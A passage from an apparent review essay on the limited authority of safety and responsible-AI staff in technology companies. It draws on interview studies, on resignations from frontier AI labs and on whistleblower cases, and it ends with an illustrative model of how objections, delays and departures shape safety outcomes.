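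*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, also warns against treating safety culture as a component with a predictable effect on risk. Vaughan's account agrees with much of the NASA simulation, but the two aren't independent because she worked on the staff of the board whose report the modellers used.

### Staff who can advise but not decide

Interviews in technology companies show that a lot depends on who has the authority to delay a product. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). All of them worked on responsible AI, the industry's term for work on fairness, accountability and related concerns. Eleven volunteered outside their official jobs, and more than half worked alone. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues conducted 25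 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and conferences.

Most product teams were friendly to the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, but the staff could only make recommendations. Product managers controlled the time and money and resisted advice that would delay a launch. Teams often asked for a review after they had trained a model, when it was too late to change much. At a workshop run by Rakova and colleagues, several groups recommended a power to veto AI systems regardless of other considerations.

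Safety staff who have no veto need the support of influential colleagues. Several people told Rakova and colleagues that others listened to their concerns because of their seniority. One man in Ali and colleagues' study would find out who had the most influence on a product team before presenting his results. Reorganisations can destroy these relationships, and an intern in the same study had three bosses in three months. A model that tracks only the number of safety staff would not capture the loss of these relationships.

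Metrics also put safety staff at a disadvantage, because companies can count launches and revenue but not harms that never happened. The same intern had to look for proof that his company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by restricting it, and he never saw evidence that strong.

Most of the organisations that Rakova and colleagues heard about acted only under outside pressure, especially from the press. This supports the models in which public harm leads to a response. But staff also raised the prospect of press coverage before anything had gone wrong, by asking in meetings what would happen if the news organisation ProPublica found out. Balabanova and colleagues' model leaves out this effect because its journalists influence companies only through users.

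Objecting can harm the person who does it. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work told Ali and colleagues that he left partly because he expected to become a whistleblower without protection. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes moral fatigue among staff who keep raising concerns about fairness, particularly when they do so alone. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees had also left their organisations within a year, but the paper doesn't give their reasons.

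Conditions have improved somewhat since those interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies that appeared up to August 2025 and found greater awareness and more routine procedures, but staff still often lacked training and support from their organisations.

### Accounts from frontier companies

Many of these interviewees worked on fairness, whereas safety teams at frontier AI companies focus on catastrophic risks. Those teams might have more influence, since their companies' chief executives speak publicly about the same risks. The available accounts of these teams come mostly from people who left, and describe some similar problems.

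In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. According to a New Yorker investigation summarised by Tech Brew, the team received only about 1% to 2%. Like NASA's safety staff, it depended for resources on the organisation it was supposed to check. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks.

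Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that staff constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026).

David Robinson's account is the closest to Vaughan's. He led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and left after three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. In an October 2026 essay, he blamed a "broken" culture in which the company moves from launch to launch without enough care, as summarised in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. OpenAI replied that it keeps tightening its safety procedures and doesn't hesitate to delay a launch when necessary, according to ynet's *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI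 ומזהיר*. The company did shelve a release in September, which supports that reply. The shelving would be counted as safe play in a model with one decision-maker, regardless of whether the safety staff had won an argument or managers had acted on their own.

A modeller who counted every departure as the result of an overruled safety objection would get the rate of such objections wrong, and would miss people who object publicly and keep their jobs. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing sensitive information, ynet reported, but this doesn't establish that it punished them for objecting. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September because he feared that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Some of his colleagues publicly supported his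 view but stayed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

### Four assumptions

The race and regulator models rely on assumptions that fit badly with this fieldwork.

| Assumption | What the fieldwork found | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Each company has one decision-maker | Safety staff advise, while product managers control launches | A company may adopt a rule without changing its launch decisions |
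| Companies know the payoffs | Staff can rarely measure the harm they prevent | Companies may give safety less weight than its true value |
| Everyone can tell safe choices from unsafe ones | NASA's engineers and managers thought that flying with known faults was safe | Penalties may have less effect than the model predicts |
| Roles stay fixed | Volunteers do safety work, and reorganisations break up working relationships | A team may lose influence without losing staff |

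Modeling a company as a single decision-maker is still reasonable if its internal arguments usually end the same way. A safety team that always loses has no effect on the company's choices, and one that always wins makes the company safe. The simplification fails when competition changes how often the team wins, or when losing makes its members less willing to object next time.

### Who takes part in the fieldwork

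Fieldwork has its own biases, partly because access is limited. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Employees may also censor themselves with outside reviewers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that this is more likely when they would all benefit from a release or a rise in the company's value. Staff could therefore become more guarded as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares to the public.

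Researchers can get interviews at frontier companies. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with current and former research scientists there, but they were about automating AI research, not the authority of safety teams. Researchers observe people at work much less often. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people while they work. About 80% of the studies included participants from the US, while only nine included anyone from Asia.

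Selection bias probably makes safety teams look weaker than they are, because people who win their arguments have less reason to resign and write an essay about it. But the employees with the most to fear may refuse to talk. Much of the research also concentrates on committed advocates, as *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out, so it provides less evidence about the colleagues they have to persuade.

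Hindsight affects the NASA evidence. Vaughan notes that after Columbia, people looked for everything that had gone wrong and tended to overlook the accidents that NASA's reforms had prevented. Her comparison also covers only two accidents. To find out how dangerous it is to accept an anomaly, someone would have to count all the anomalies NASA accepted, including those that never caused harm.

### A model with a safety team in it

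None of the AI models in the earlier sections lets a company's safety team make its own choices. An initial search found no published model that does, though one may exist. The closest example is the Red Team in Ghosh's simulated company, but it never has to decide whether an objection is worth the risk.

The following sketch is this reference's own, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a company has 20 safety staff, who notice 20 serious problems a year at times spread evenly over the weeks of testing before a launch. Each problem then goes through four steps:

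1. The employee who notices it decides whether to object.
2. The objection takes *d* weeks to reach the managers.
3. If it arrives before the launch, the managers uphold it with probability *u*. Otherwise it fails.
4. If it fails, the employee decides whether to leave.

With *w* weeks of testing, an objection succeeds with probability *u*(1 − *d*/*w*), where *d* is the reporting delay in weeks. The table assumes a delay of four weeks. Half the staff object to every serious problem they notice. The other half are cautious and object only if the probability of success times the value they place on preventing the harm is greater than the value they place on avoiding the personal consequences of objecting. If those values are 8 and 2, they need a chance of success above 0.25.

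| Weeks of testing | Timely objections upheld | Chance of success | Cautious staff object | Problems fixed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 0.40 | Yes | 8 |
| 6 | 60% | 0.20 | No | 2 |
| 12 | 30% | 0.20 | No | 2 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.10 | No | 1 |

Halving the testing time in the first row cuts the number of fixes from eight to two. A model that ignored the staff's choices would predict four. The managers are as willing to listen as before, but more objections arrive too late, so the cautious staff stop raising them. Halving the reporting delay as well would bring the number back to eight.

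A law that protected objectors could reduce their personal loss from speaking up. If that loss fell from 2 to 1.5, cautious staff would speak up in the second and third rows, which would double the number of fixes. The last row would not change, because objections there would still be too unlikely to succeed.

Departures add a slower effect. In the third row, staff make ten objections a year and eight of them fail. Suppose one in five failed objections leads the objector to leave, and only half of the replacements are as outspoken. After five years the team still has 20 people, but it makes about a third fewer objections. An outsider who saw only the number of staff and the number of objections might conclude that the company's products had become safer.

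An auditor could estimate how often managers uphold objections by comparing a company's log of objections with its launch decisions. The log would need to include objections that staff raised in conversation and then dropped. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said that companies had failed to implement some of their recommendations. This figure can't provide a value for *u*, because it counts an auditor with one ignored recommendation the same as an auditor with fifty.

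*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) offers a starting point for estimating the reporting delay. It covers 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries, at least two thirds of whom made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. The sample comes from lists of famous cases in which the report succeeded, so it leaves out people who gave up. A year is also too coarse a measure for AI companies. Robinson's 12 launch reports in three and a half years averaged one every three and a half months, so a delay of four months could outlast the gap between two launches. The dates in a company's problem-tracking system would give a better estimate.

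Personnel records matched to the log of objections could show how often people leave after an objection fails. Researchers should compare this rate with the departure rate among colleagues who made no objection, since people also leave for better jobs. Public resignations can't provide the first rate because they don't show how many people stayed after an objection failed.

Beri and Baker's cases can also help modellers estimate the personal cost of speaking up and the value staff place on preventing harm. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing damaged the careers of roughly half. At least 87% had a moral motive, while only 27% had a financial one, so a model that counted only money would leave out the main reason people spoke up. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their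 last one outside, so a fuller model would let staff go to a regulator or the press. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that US whistleblower protections are generally weaker in private companies than in government, so AI staff may risk more by going outside than NASA's own employees did.
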